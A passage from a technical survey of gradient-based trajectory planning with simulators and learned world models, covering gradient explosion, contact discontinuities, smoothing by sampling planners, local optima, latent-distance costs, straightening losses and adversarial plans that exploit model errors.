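Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, is the usual first remedy. Metz and colleagues tried many combinations of clipping strength and learning rate on the Ant and found none that worked. Parmas and colleagues explain that this is expected because clipping limits the damage from a random gradient direction but doesn't improve the direction.

A planner that refines several plans at once can clip each plan's gradient separately, so that one exploding gradient doesn't shrink the others. *∇Mimic* (2026) reports a test of SHAC, a method that trains policies with exact simulator gradients, on whole-body control of a humanoid robot. Every run ended with exploding gradients. In one update with 131,072 samples, one sample's gradient was 2.2 billion times the median, while most of the batch looked normal. Clipping by the norm of the whole batch would have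 scaled all the other gradients down to almost nothing.

Clipping should also come before Adam's update. Suppose one gradient at step 50 of a 100-step search is 1,000 times its usual size. With Adam's default settings, the affected coordinate drifts by seven or eight times the learning rate. Its later steps are then roughly 100 times too small, because the large gradient stays in Adam's running average of squared gradients for much longer than the search lasts.

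### Contact and other jumps

Contact can make the gradient uninformative even in a single step. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* with a payoff that jumps from 0 to 1 when an action $x$ passes zero. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to the action, the average payoff rises smoothly with $x$ and has a slope of about 0.4 at $x = 0$. The slope of the payoff itself is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, and random samples practically never land exactly there. Averaging the exact slopes therefore gives zero, however many samples one takes. This estimate is biased, but its zero variance makes it look reliable.

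Without noise there is no average to estimate, but the planner can still lack a useful gradient. If the pusher in Push-T passes just beside the block, slightly changing its path doesn't move the block, so the block contributes nothing to the gradient that would move the pusher toward it.

Many simulators replace the jump with a steep ramp, for instance by modeling contact as a stiff spring. The gradient estimate is then correct on average, but the estimate from a single batch can still be far off. Suppose the payoff rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01. The slope on the ramp is 100, and about 0.4% of the noisy samples land on it. In about two thirds of 100-sample batches, no sample lands on the ramp, so the estimate is exactly zero and again shows no variance. If one sample does, the estimate is 1.0, which is two and a half times too large. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It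 gets worse as the ramp is made narrower to model the physics more realistically.

Their experiments compare averaged exact gradients with estimates that use only cost values, under the same noise. One task was to find 200 forces on a block that would push a second block to a goal, which is trajectory optimization in the sense used here. Exact gradients did better with a soft contact spring (stiffness 10), but value-based estimates did better with a stiff one (stiffness 1,000). In a friction task, descent with exact gradients was faster until the object slid off the box it rested on, which could not be foreseen from the gradient. Another task was to transfer as much momentum as possible from a ball to a pivoting bar. Descent with exact gradients kept improving the hit until the ball missed the bar, and the search didn't recover. Descent with value-based estimates converged to a safer hit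 because some of the noisy samples had already missed.

These results depend on how a simulator treats contact. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the options and their drawbacks. Modeling contact with springs alters the physics and forces a trade-off between stiffness and smoothness. Randomized smoothing needs many samples. Some simulators run one contact model forward and differentiate another, so the result may not be the gradient of the simulated cost. Two simulators that agree on the physics can therefore return different gradients for the same plan.

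Bias may also be a smaller problem in practice than variance. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that switching estimators near a jump makes learning more robust on the discontinuous test problems from earlier work. On robotics tasks, however, they got strong results without looking for jumps, by weighting the two kinds of estimate at each step according to their variance. They conclude that controlling variance carefully often matters more in practice.

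### Learned models can smooth or roughen the cost

A world model has no contact solver, and its gradient is always that of the function that made the prediction. How rough that function is depends on training. Metz and colleagues expect learned models to behave better than simulators because a network replaces a long chain of operations with a shallow one, but they did not test this. Learned models may also smooth out contact. If the latent state doesn't determine whether the pusher touches the block, the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average of the two outcomes, so the prediction changes gradually instead of jumping. In a more accurate model this change would be steeper, so better predictions could come with less useful gradients.

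The cart and pole results show that learning doesn't remove chaos. Spieler and Behnke compared a learned model with the true dynamics on a pendulum task, using three random seeds. They measured the variance of the planner's gradients and a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared mean gradient divided by the variance. With the true dynamics, the gradients neither exploded nor vanished as the horizon grew, and the ratio stayed stable. With the learned model, the variance rose markedly over longer horizons. For Grad-MPC, an earlier planner that starts from random action sequences, the ratio fell sharply beyond ten steps.

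Spieler and Behnke's own planner, Dream-MPC, starts from a learned policy's actions, and its gradients degraded much less. Their variance grew with the horizon but remained bounded. Spieler and Behnke infer that bad gradients depend on the starting plan as well as the world model's architecture. One explanation is that the policy's actions keep the rollout in states the model has learned well. Another is that random starting plans are further apart from each other, in which case some of the measured variance reflects real differences in slope.

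A pendulum has no contacts, so the learned model had no jumps to smooth and could hardly do better than the simulator. The comparison may come out differently elsewhere. Spieler and Behnke cite a 2025 finding by Georgiev and colleagues that learned models can improve the signal-to-noise ratio on some problems.

For models trained on images, the evidence is mostly visual. Psenka and colleagues took latent states far from the goal and moved each one slightly along the gradient of the distance between its predicted successor and the goal. The model then predicted that doing nothing would reach the goal in one step. The state Jacobian must be very large in such directions, which have nothing to do with physical motion. DINO-WM's latent state has about 75,000 numbers, so it can have many directions that the training data never covered. A rollout's backward pass multiplies by these Jacobians at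 every step, although the optimizer can change the states only through the actions. Psenka and colleagues found that gradients with respect to actions were better behaved.

They also plotted the cost of 50-move Push-T plans along two random directions, and the surface is jagged. They don't show the simulator's surface, so we can't tell whether the roughness comes from contact or from the network. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) plotted both surfaces in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, on a plane through an expert's actions and two plans found by gradient descent. To get the simulator's surface, they ran every action sequence on a 50-by-50 grid through the simulator and encoded the result. The learned and simulated surfaces had a similar overall shape, with low cost around the expert's actions. But the spacing between neighboring grid points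 is about 5% of the distance between the expert's actions and a planned sequence, so the plot would miss any finer ripples, which are the ones that make gradients unreliable.

### Gaussian smoothing

Averaging the cost over random changes to the plan removes fine roughness. For noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the plan's $d$ coordinates, the smoothed cost and its gradient are

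$$J_\sigma(a) = \mathbb{E}\,[J(a+\varepsilon)], \qquad \nabla J_\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[J(a+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon].$$

The second formula contains no derivative of $J$, so exploding Jacobians can't enter it. Psenka and colleagues use this to prove a bound on the slope:

$$\lVert \nabla J_\sigma(a)\rVert \;\le\; \frac{c_d}{\sigma}\,\max |J|, \qquad c_d \approx \sqrt{d}.$$

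For a Push-T plan of 50 numbers and noise of size 1, the slope can't exceed about seven times the largest cost.

Metz and colleagues illustrate the effect with ripples on a wide bowl. For example, if the cost is $J(x) = 0.1\sin(20x) + x^2/100$, the bowl has a slope of 0.1 near $x = 5$, but the ripples add between −2 and 2 to that slope, so the exact gradient has the wrong sign at about 48% of points there. Averaging the cost over Gaussian noise in $x$ with standard deviation 0.3 shrinks the ripples by a factor of about 65 million and leaves the slope of the bowl unchanged.

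A planner still has to estimate the smoothed slope from samples, and the variance of the estimate depends on the method. Averaging the exact slopes at noisy points gives a variance of about 2 per sample, while averaging $(J(x+\varepsilon) - J(x))\,\varepsilon/\sigma^2$, which uses only values of $J$, gives less than 0.2. If the ripples were ten times finer, the first variance would rise to about 200 and the second would hardly change. For gentle ripples, the exact slopes have the lower variance. Suh and colleagues derive a variance bound for value-based estimates that grows with the horizon times the number of action dimensions, which is a weakness in large problems.

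MPPI performs a form of this smoothing. With a sampling spread of $\sigma$ and unlimited samples, its mean moves by

$$\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu = \sigma^2\,\nabla_\mu \log \mathbb{E}\,\big[\exp(-J(\mu+\varepsilon)/\tau)\big].$$

MPPI's update is a gradient step on a smoothed function, even though MPPI never differentiates the model. If the cutoff stays fixed, CEM's mean follows the same formula, with the exponential replaced by 1 for candidates it keeps and 0 for the rest. Neither planner descends the average cost, because both give the best candidates more weight. Halving $\sigma$ doubles the slope that the bound allows, so the smoothing weakens as the planners narrow their search, and roughness that is smoothed out in CEM's first round can affect its last round.

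This explains well why a sampler tolerates ripples and, given enough samples near a contact, jumps. It explains less when the cost is badly conditioned. Smoothing a quadratic only adds a constant, so the curvature of $3.8\times10^8$ in the 50-step example is unchanged. A sampler with a spread of 1 would draw candidates whose final $z$ typically misses the goal by about 14,000. Those misses would determine nearly every ranking, so $y$ would have almost no effect on which candidates are chosen. Smoothing also doesn't help with the dial with the doubling angle, because its cost consists entirely of fine ripples, which average out to a flat surface.

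In the Push-T experiments of Psenka and colleagues, CEM, a sampling planner, lost its advantage over gradient descent as the horizon grew. They counted a plan as successful if it reached the goal in the learned model, so errors in the model's predictions didn't affect the comparison. At 40 moves CEM succeeded in 61.4% of 500 trials and gradient descent in 51.0%, but gradient descent led by 37.6% to 30.2% at 50 moves and by 6.4% to 2.8% at 80. If roughness were the main difference between the two kinds of planner, CEM's advantage should have grown with the horizon, because the Jacobian products get longer. A plan of 80 moves has 160 numbers, and the difficulty of sampling in that many dimensions probably outweighed whatever CEM gained from smoothing.

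Spieler and Behnke's results with recurrent world models are mixed as well. They compared Grad-MPC with PlaNet, which plans with CEM, using 1,000 candidates, ten rounds and a horizon of 12 for both. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with chaotic dynamics, both had an average return of 7, while Dreamer's policy reached 134. PlaNet did better on a running task with a simulated cheetah (535 against 438), and Grad-MPC did better on one with a two-legged walker (382 against 228). These differences are uncertain because each task had only three seeds, but the results give little support to the idea that smoothing generally protects samplers from chaos.

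## Why does gradient descent stop at poor plans?

Gradient descent can fail even when its gradients are exact and the cost surface is smooth. It stops at a local optimum, a plan whose cost no small change can lower, and that plan can be far worse than the best one. The problem is older than learned models. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) gives the example of potential fields from the 1980s, which steered a robot downhill on a cost that fell toward the goal and rose near obstacles.

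### Walls, blocks and plateaus

Suppose a ball at (0, 0) has to reach (2, 0), and a wall at $x = 1$ extends 1.5 units above and below the direct route. The plan has three moves: up by $u$, right by 2, and down by $w$. If $u$ and $w$ are zero, the ball runs into the wall and ends at (1, 0). As long as $u$ is below 1.5, the squared distance from the final position to the goal is

$$J = 1 + (u - w)^2.$$

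The gradient at $u = w = 0$ is zero, so it gives no direction toward the detour. Changing only $u$ or only $w$ makes the plan worse. Raising both together leaves the cost at exactly 1 until the ball clears the wall, when the cost drops to 0.

Costs on intermediate states turn this flat stretch into a hill:

| Detour height, $u = w$ | Cost on the final state | Sum of costs on all three states |
|---|---|---|
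| 0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 1.5 (clears the wall) | 0 | 8.5 |

With the summed cost, the plan that hits the wall scores better than the one that reaches the goal. Even a perfect search over $u$ and $w$ would therefore leave the ball at the wall, so the error is now in how the cost ranks plans rather than in the search. Weights that double at each step, which Agrawal and colleagues use in mazes, narrow the gap, but the plan that hits the wall still scores better, at 10 against 10.75.

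In Push-T, if the pusher is touching the block's left side and the block has to move left, pushing moves the block the wrong way and backing off slightly leaves it where it is. The pusher has to leave the block, circle it and push from the right. Psenka and colleagues plotted the distance to the goal along a successful trajectory and note that such trajectories often have to move away from the goal before they approach it. A cost on the final state doesn't penalize this detour. But gradient descent has to build the detour from small changes that each lower the final cost, and a plan with half the detour often ends farther from the goal than a plan with none.

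The goal image also shows where the pusher should end up. If no small change to the plan moves the block the right way, the gradient may come entirely from the pusher's position. Descent then moves the pusher to its goal position and leaves the block untouched.

When no small change to the pusher's path makes contact, the cost is nearly flat around the plan, and plain gradient descent behaves as if it had converged. Adam's rescaling of the gradient may keep the plan changing, but in a direction that depends on small errors in the model. Contact also makes costs on intermediate states hard to use. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* includes these costs in mazes but scores only the final state within the planning horizon on Push-T, because the dynamics switch between contact and no contact. Agrawal and colleagues instead gave early states the most weight on Push-T.

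In short-horizon experiments, Psenka and colleagues counted success inside the learned model, so every failure on a reachable goal is a search error. On a task with a wall, gradient descent failed in 7% to 8% of 500 trials at horizons of 10, 20 and 30 moves, while CEM failed in at most 2%. Local optima are a likelier explanation than exploding products of Jacobians, which would probably have caused more failures at longer horizons. On Push-T the failure rate did rise with the horizon, from 1% to 31% for gradient descent and from 0% to 24% for CEM, so sampling evidently doesn't remove the difficulty there.

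Some fixes change the search but keep the same cost function, for instance by adding noise to intermediate states or starting from a learned policy's actions. Adversarial training of the world model can also smooth the cost surface. Other fixes change the cost function or the latent space in which the planner measures cost. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering*, for example, adds a term that steers the planner away from places the agent has already visited.

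### Latent distance and steps to the goal

The ball's cost was the true distance to the goal, but a JEPA planner uses the distance between embeddings, which can misrepresent how far away the goal is even when no obstacle is in the way.

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) tests the latent cost on its own by rendering an image of the ball at every legal position in a U-shaped maze and comparing each image's embedding with that of the goal. The test involves no rollouts, so prediction errors can't affect it. The cost was often informative near the goal, but farther away it could favor a position that looked similar but lay across a wall.

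Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, made a similar measurement for a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door. These are averages over 7,140 pairs of positions, some of the distance bands omitted:

| True distance between positions | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
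| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Nearly all the increase in cost with distance from the goal comes at short range. Beyond about 80 units the cost is almost flat, and beyond about 120 it falls slightly, so gradient descent can lead away from the goal.

The effect of a misleading latent distance depends on whether the agent can reach the goal within the planning horizon. The goal's own embedding always has a distance of zero, so if the agent can reach the goal in time, the plan that does so is still the best one. Bad geometry only makes that plan harder to find, which is a search error. If the goal is out of reach, the planner has to choose among states that all fall short, and a misleading distance makes it choose the wrong one, which is a ranking error.

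Singh's planner, CEM with a horizon of 25 moves, reached 94% of goals that were 25 recorded steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started. The world model's predictions were not the main problem, because after 75 moves, three times the planning horizon, their error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

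The embedding also contained the position information the planner needed, since a linear readout recovered the agent's position with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Singh therefore kept the model and replaced only the cost. Using the distance between decoded positions as the cost raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. Using a small network trained to predict how many steps separate two frames of a recording raised it to 98%, even though the network's output tracked spatial distance less closely. For pairs of positions equally far apart, this network's cost was 24% higher when the wall lay between them. The original latent cost was 4% lower across the wall, and the distance between decoded positions does not depend on the wall.

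The learned cost worked less well with the original LeWorldModel weights. Success rose from 14% to 70% with decoded positions, but only to 34% with the learned cost. The model predicts less accurately with those weights, and the learned cost performed worse on predicted embeddings than on encoded images. Training it on both reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These results come from 50 trials per setting in one environment, with one training run per model.

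Latent distance is also useful only at short range in other environments. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) covers five environments and six image representations. Latent distance ranked moves correctly next to the goal, but in every navigation environment it stopped indicating the right direction once the goal was more than a few steps away on a graph of recorded states. The paper's planner aims at nearby states on recorded routes instead of the distant goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) keeps the distant goal but measures the shortest path to it through a graph of training embeddings. For the farthest goals in its tests, this raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 27% to 95% on TwoRoom and from 81% to 100% on Reacher.

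A graph distance that depends on the nearest recorded state suits samplers better than gradient planners, because it changes in jumps and is flat in between. A gradient planner would need a smoothed version.

### Training distance as a value function

A learned cost can also be built into the encoder. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder $E$ so that the negative distance between two embeddings approximates a value function,

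$$V(s, g) = -\lVert E(s) - E(g) \rVert,$$

where each step spent away from the goal $g$ costs 1. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, the training error is

$$\delta = -1 + \gamma V(s', g) - V(s, g),$$

and the loss is $\tau\delta^2$ if $\delta$ is positive and $(1-\tau)\delta^2$ if it is negative. The discount factor $\gamma$ and the weight $\tau$ are both close to 1. A positive error means that the step led somewhere better than the current estimate implied. Because such errors count for much more, the estimate leans toward the best continuation in the data. This matters when the recordings consist of random movement, in which an average continuation wastes many steps.

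With discounting, a state $n$ steps from the goal should have a latent distance of $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$ from it. If $\gamma$ is 0.98, moving one step closer lowers the cost by about 0.8 at 10 steps from the goal but by only 0.13 at 100 steps. Destrade and colleagues give this weak signal as one reason their distances are less reliable far from the goal. Another is that random training pairs rarely cover long distances well. They suggest a hierarchy of representations, with higher levels handling longer transitions.

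They also tried a quasi-distance, which can assign different costs to going from A to B and from B to A. In Push-T, for instance, the pusher can easily shove the block into a corner but may be unable to get it out. The tests used a room with a randomly placed wall and door, recorded with small or large moves, and mazes with layouts absent from the training data:

| Training of the encoder | Wall, small moves | Wall, large moves | Maze |
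|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with a penalty against collapse | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value function, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value function, quasi-distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The maze results come from 80 trials, so the quasi-distance's lead over the prediction-trained encoder there is about seven successes. Training the encoder on the value and prediction losses together did worse than training it on the value loss first and fitting the predictor afterwards. Evidently, an embedding that makes prediction easy doesn't always make distances meaningful.

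All of these plans came from MPPI with 2,000 samples. A cost that falls steadily along every route to the goal should help gradient descent at least as much as it helps MPPI, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Straightening latent trajectories

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* changes the geometry without learning a value function. The idea comes from a hypothesis about human vision, according to which the visual system turns complex video into straighter internal trajectories. For three consecutive embeddings, let $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ and $v_{t+1} = z_{t+2} - z_{t+1}$. The training loss adds a curvature penalty to the prediction error:

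$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}\right).$$

The term in parentheses is 0 if the trajectory continues straight ahead, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it reverses. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 in most experiments.

Straightness matters because the distance between two latent states can be a poor measure of the number of steps between them when the trajectory curves. For example, a trajectory that bends through a full circle ends at zero distance from its start, however many steps it took. Distance is proportional to the number of steps if the trajectory is straight and its steps are equal in length, but the straightness penalty controls only the direction of each step.

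Straightening also has a theoretical argument in its favor, which uses the linear model $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t$. It assumes that $A$ is within $\varepsilon < 1$ of the identity matrix, so that the latent state changes little unless an action changes it. The condition number $\kappa$ of the planning cost is the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero curvature, and the number of gradient steps needed grows roughly in proportion to it. For a horizon $H$, it satisfies

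$$\kappa \;\le\; \kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(H-1)},$$

where $\kappa(B)$ measures how unevenly actions in different directions move the latent state. If $\kappa(B)$ is 1 and the horizon is 50, the bound is about 7 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

The theorem explains faster convergence but not escape from local optima. With linear dynamics and a squared distance, the cost surface is a bowl, possibly with flat directions, and every local optimum is also a global one. The evidence on local optima is a plot for a single Push-T problem. It shows, for each first action on a grid, the lowest cost achievable by optimizing the remaining actions. After straightening, the plotted surface was closer to a single bowl.

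As a broader test, the table gives a gradient planner's success rates on goals that the agent can reach within 25 moves, averaged over three sets of 50 episodes. The first figure in each cell is for executing a whole plan, and the second is for replanning after every model step.

| Latent space | Wall | U-shaped maze | Medium maze | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM's frozen features | 53% / 77% | 35% / 81% | 41% / 77% | 56% / 66% |
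| Learned compression | 80% / 91% | 44% / 81% | 72% / 97% | 70% / 79% |
| Learned compression and straightening | 91% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 83% / 99% | 77% / 85% |

A small network compresses each image patch from 384 numbers to 8. Without replanning, this compression accounts for most of the improvement over DINO-WM on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, the U-shaped maze, compression added 9 points and the curvature penalty added another 50. The paper attributes the gain from compression partly to implicit straightening, since an encoder trained to be predictable already produces straighter trajectories. A smaller latent space may also be easier to predict and search.

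Straightening seems to fix only some of the causes of poor plans. For goals 50 moves away, with replanning and learned compression, the straightening penalty raised success in the medium maze from 72% to 88%. On Push-T, success went from 27% to 24%, a difference within the noise. Straightening can turn the route around a wall into a straight line, but it doesn't make an untouched block respond to small changes in the plan. Prediction errors also contributed, since the predicted outcome of some failed plans didn't match the simulator.

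In the mazes, distances in the straightened latent space closely matched shortest-path distances, although the training trajectories were far from optimal. One maze variant teleports the agent to the left side whenever it touches the right wall. In an example from the paper, the planner used the teleporter to reach its goal, so latent distance there reflected travel time more closely than it reflected appearance.

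### Control geometry

A curvature penalty also punishes real turns. If the pusher turns left, its latent trajectory should turn as well. Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, compare the angles between latent changes with the angles between the actions that caused them. Over a short window of $N$ steps, with $\Delta z_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$, their loss is

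$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CGS}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{t \ne s} \big[\cos(\Delta z_t, \Delta z_s) - \cos(a_t, a_s)\big]^2.$$

Two actions in the same direction should change the latent state in the same direction, and perpendicular actions should change it in perpendicular directions. Under the assumptions of the linear analysis, the loss reaches zero only if $A$ is the identity and actions of equal size move the latent state equally far, whatever the direction of the action. The second condition means the condition number $\kappa(B)$ is 1, which temporal straightening doesn't ensure.

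Fu and Ning also work out why samplers need this geometry. With a linear model and unlimited samples, an MPPI update multiplies the remaining error along a direction of curvature $k$ by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2 k/\tau},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sampling spread and $\tau$ the temperature. Suppose $\sigma^2/\tau$ is 0.1. Along a direction with curvature 100, each update leaves 9% of the error. Along one with curvature 1 it leaves 91%, so more than a third of the error remains after ten updates. Unlike gradient descent, MPPI can't diverge in this idealized case, but uneven curvature slows it down too. Increasing $\sigma^2/\tau$ would speed up both directions but give nearly all the weight to a few samples.

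They tested both kinds of straightening on LeWorldModel. Gradient descent took 100 Adam steps, and the samplers ran 30 rounds of 128 candidates.

| Planner | Training | Push-T | Cube | TwoRoom | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | LeWorldModel | 85% | 59% | 41% | 77% |
| | + temporal straightening | 83% | 65% | 65% | 81% |
| | + control geometry | 89% | 71% | 71% | 82% |
| CEM | LeWorldModel | 89% | 63% | 77% | 83% |
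| | + temporal straightening | 87% | 73% | 97% | 81% |
| | + control geometry | 92% | 77% | 95% | 81% |
| MPPI | LeWorldModel | 64% | 59% | 92% | 65% |
| | + temporal straightening | 65% | 75% | 97% | 64% |
| | + control geometry | 77% | 79% | 97% | 67% |

Standard deviations of 3 to 10 points are common here, so the smaller differences mean little. Gradient descent improved most on TwoRoom, the task with a wall, where it was far behind both samplers with the unmodified model. That fits with a local optimum at the wall that samplers can jump over. Temporal straightening made little difference on Push-T, where LeWorldModel's trajectories were already fairly straight.

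The control-geometry loss matches the angles between actions, which is a poor target for the fingertip's motion on Reacher. On Push-T, the action alone almost completely determines how the pusher moves, with an $R^2$ of 0.999. On Reacher, the action alone does not predict how the fingertip moves ($R^2$ of about zero), because the same joint command moves it in different directions depending on how the arm is bent. Adding the arm's current state raises the $R^2$ to 0.98. The loss made the fingertip's motion harder to decode linearly from the latent changes, and CEM's success fell slightly, but gradient descent still gained about five points.

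### High straightness with weaker planning

A straighter latent space isn't always better. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) compared three models on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The first was LeWorldModel, the second learned to infer the action from two consecutive embeddings, and the third also learned to predict measured physical states. Straightness is the average cosine between consecutive latent changes, so higher values mean less curvature.

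| Model | Straightness | Components for 95% of latent motion | Success with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 17 | 74% |
| Action inference | 0.62 | 30 | 85% |
| Action inference and physical states | 0.55 | 33 | 87% |

The straighter a model's latent trajectories, the lower its success rate. The third column suggests why. LeWorldModel's latent state has 192 dimensions, but 17 directions account for nearly all its motion along a trajectory. In the extreme case, where all motion lies on one line, ten steps with a single reversal would have an average cosine of 0.78, even though such a representation could hardly describe a cube that moves and rotates in three dimensions. LeWorldModel's trajectories showed a milder form of this, mostly straight with a few near-reversals.

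The three models in this comparison differ in their training signals as well as their straightness, and LeWorldModel's success rate comes from its original paper, so the comparison doesn't show that straightening is harmful. Fu and Ning changed only the added loss, and on their cube task temporal straightening raised average success with all three planners. The two results are compatible if straightening helps a model that still represents the necessary motion, but we can't tell from a high straightness score whether a model does.

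### The LeJEPA planning theorem

If an encoder could recover the true state of the world, latent distance would equal true distance. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves conditions under which this happens. LeJEPA is the training method that LeWorldModel extends to actions. It pulls together the embeddings of related views, such as two frames of a video, and has the same Gaussian penalty as LeWorldModel.

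In their theorem, the true state $s$ consists of independent Gaussian variables, and each variable changes between views by

$$s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. An unknown, possibly very nonlinear process turns the state into an image. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best possible encoder has the output $Qs$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The proof splits any encoder into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. Between two views, the part of degree $d$ has a correlation of $\rho^d$. With $\rho = 0.9$, that is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. An encoder that maximizes agreement between views therefore has to be linear, and the Gaussian constraint rules out stretching.

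The planning theorem follows from the fact that rotations preserve distances:

$$\lVert Qs - Qs_g \rVert = \lVert s - s_g \rVert.$$

If the cost depends only on quantities that a rotation leaves unchanged, such as these distances, every action sequence has the same expected cost in the learned latent space as in the true state space. The best plan is therefore the same.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The theorem is about the encoder. It assumes that the planner has the correct action-conditioned dynamics in the new coordinates, and Klindt and colleagues don't prove that a model learns them. The encoder also has to reach the exact optimum with as many outputs as there are true variables, although a separate theorem shows that small deviations cause only small errors in the recovered state. Within the class of worlds they consider, with independent variables and additive noise, linear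 recovery is guaranteed only if the variables are Gaussian.

Robot data can easily violate this. On Reacher, whose state consists of two joint angles, encoders trained on Gaussian samples recovered the angles with an $R^2$ of up to 0.95. Encoders trained on frames from a trained policy's trajectories never exceeded an overall $R^2$ of 0.5. Those trajectories break several assumptions at once, so it's unclear from this result which one matters most. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with exploration that resembles a random walk.

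Singh's TwoRoom measurements illustrate how a latent can contain the state without recovering it. A linear readout found the position almost perfectly, but the planner's distance used all 192 numbers in the latent, and those unrelated to position probably outweighed the rest. A rotation of the state, as in the theorem, would have no such extra variation.

Even a perfect encoder would not remove the local optima. If every plan has the same cost in the latent space as in the true state space, the learned cost surface has the same shape as the true one, including the dead end at the wall and the plateau around an untouched block. Planning with the distance between decoded positions, which is close to what the theorem guarantees, reached 88% of the distant goals in TwoRoom, compared with 98% for the cost that estimated travel time.

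## Why do some plans work only inside the model?

A thorough search can find a plan that reaches the goal in the model's forecast but fails in the environment, like plan C in the invented Push-T example. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) calls such a plan adversarial, by analogy with the altered images that fool image classifiers.

### Adversarial action sequences

To fool a classifier, an attacker changes an image in whatever direction raises the score for the desired label. Tian and colleagues optimized a mosaic of colored blocks this way until a standard classifier labeled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99, even though it was still a mosaic of blocks. Gradient-based planning uses the same procedure, but it changes actions instead of pixels and lowers the planning cost instead of raising a classifier's score.

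Let $J_{\text{env}}$ be a plan's cost in the simulator and $G = J_{\text{env}} - J$ its model-simulator gap. The direction in which gradient descent moves the plan is then

$$-\nabla J = -\nabla J_{\text{env}} + \nabla G.$$

Every step is the sum of a step down the real cost and a step up the gap, which is the real cost minus the predicted cost. If the model is reasonably good, the first part dominates early in the search. Near a real optimum, the slope of the real cost shrinks and the remaining steps mostly increase the gap, so a longer search can undo earlier progress.

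The model's individual errors can be small. Take a plan of 50 numbers in which only the first, $x$, moves the agent toward a goal at distance 1. The other 49 do nothing in the environment, but the model wrongly gives each of them a seventh of the effect of $x$:

$$J = \Big(1 - x - \tfrac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{49} y_i\Big)^2, \qquad J_{\text{env}} = (1-x)^2.$$

Gradient descent from zero changes each number in proportion to its effect in the model. It stops at $x = 0.5$ and $y_i \approx 0.07$, where the predicted cost is zero but the agent has covered only half the distance. None of the 50 numbers looks unusual, but the 49 small errors together contribute as much to the model's prediction as the one real effect.

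Such errors can occur because recordings rarely vary every action independently. If an expert always pushes smoothly, the data contain almost no jerky sequences, and training does not determine what the model predicts for them. Psenka and colleagues found that latent states can be adversarial too, which matters for planners that optimize states directly.

### A large gap for gradient descent, almost none for CEM

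Agrawal and colleagues attribute the poor past performance of gradient-based planning to a mismatch between how world models are trained and how they are used. A world model learns to predict the next state along recorded trajectories, but a planner uses it to choose among sequences that nobody recorded. In the current version of their paper, they measure the gap between model and simulator on 50 PointMaze trajectories absent from the training data. The gap was large for plans found by gradient descent and almost zero for those found by CEM.

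Without replanning, CEM reached 90% of the PointMaze goals and gradient descent with Adam reached 24%. Both planners used the same kind of model, so the difference must come from the plans they found. CEM's success rate shows that the model could support good plans. But the success rates don't show which planner's plans the model scored better, so they can't settle whether the gradient planner's plans failed because of search error or ranking error.

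An earlier version of the paper, with Parthasarathy as first author, used a different measure. It ran a plan in the simulator, encoded each state, and compared the model's prediction for the next state with the encoding of the actual next state. Each prediction starts from a true state, so the measure leaves out the errors that accumulate along a rollout. On Push-T, the unmodified DINO-WM had a larger error on planned sequences than on expert ones. The planner was therefore choosing actions that led to states where even the model's single-step predictions were less accurate.

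### Online World Modeling

Agrawal and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which continue the training of a finished world model. Online World Modeling collects the planner's mistakes and trains on what really happened:

```
repeat N times:
    pick a recorded trajectory with start z₁ and end z_g
    a ← the gradient planner's actions for getting from z₁ to z_g
    run a in the simulator and encode each resulting state
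    add the actions and the encoded states to the new data
    train the world model on the new data
```

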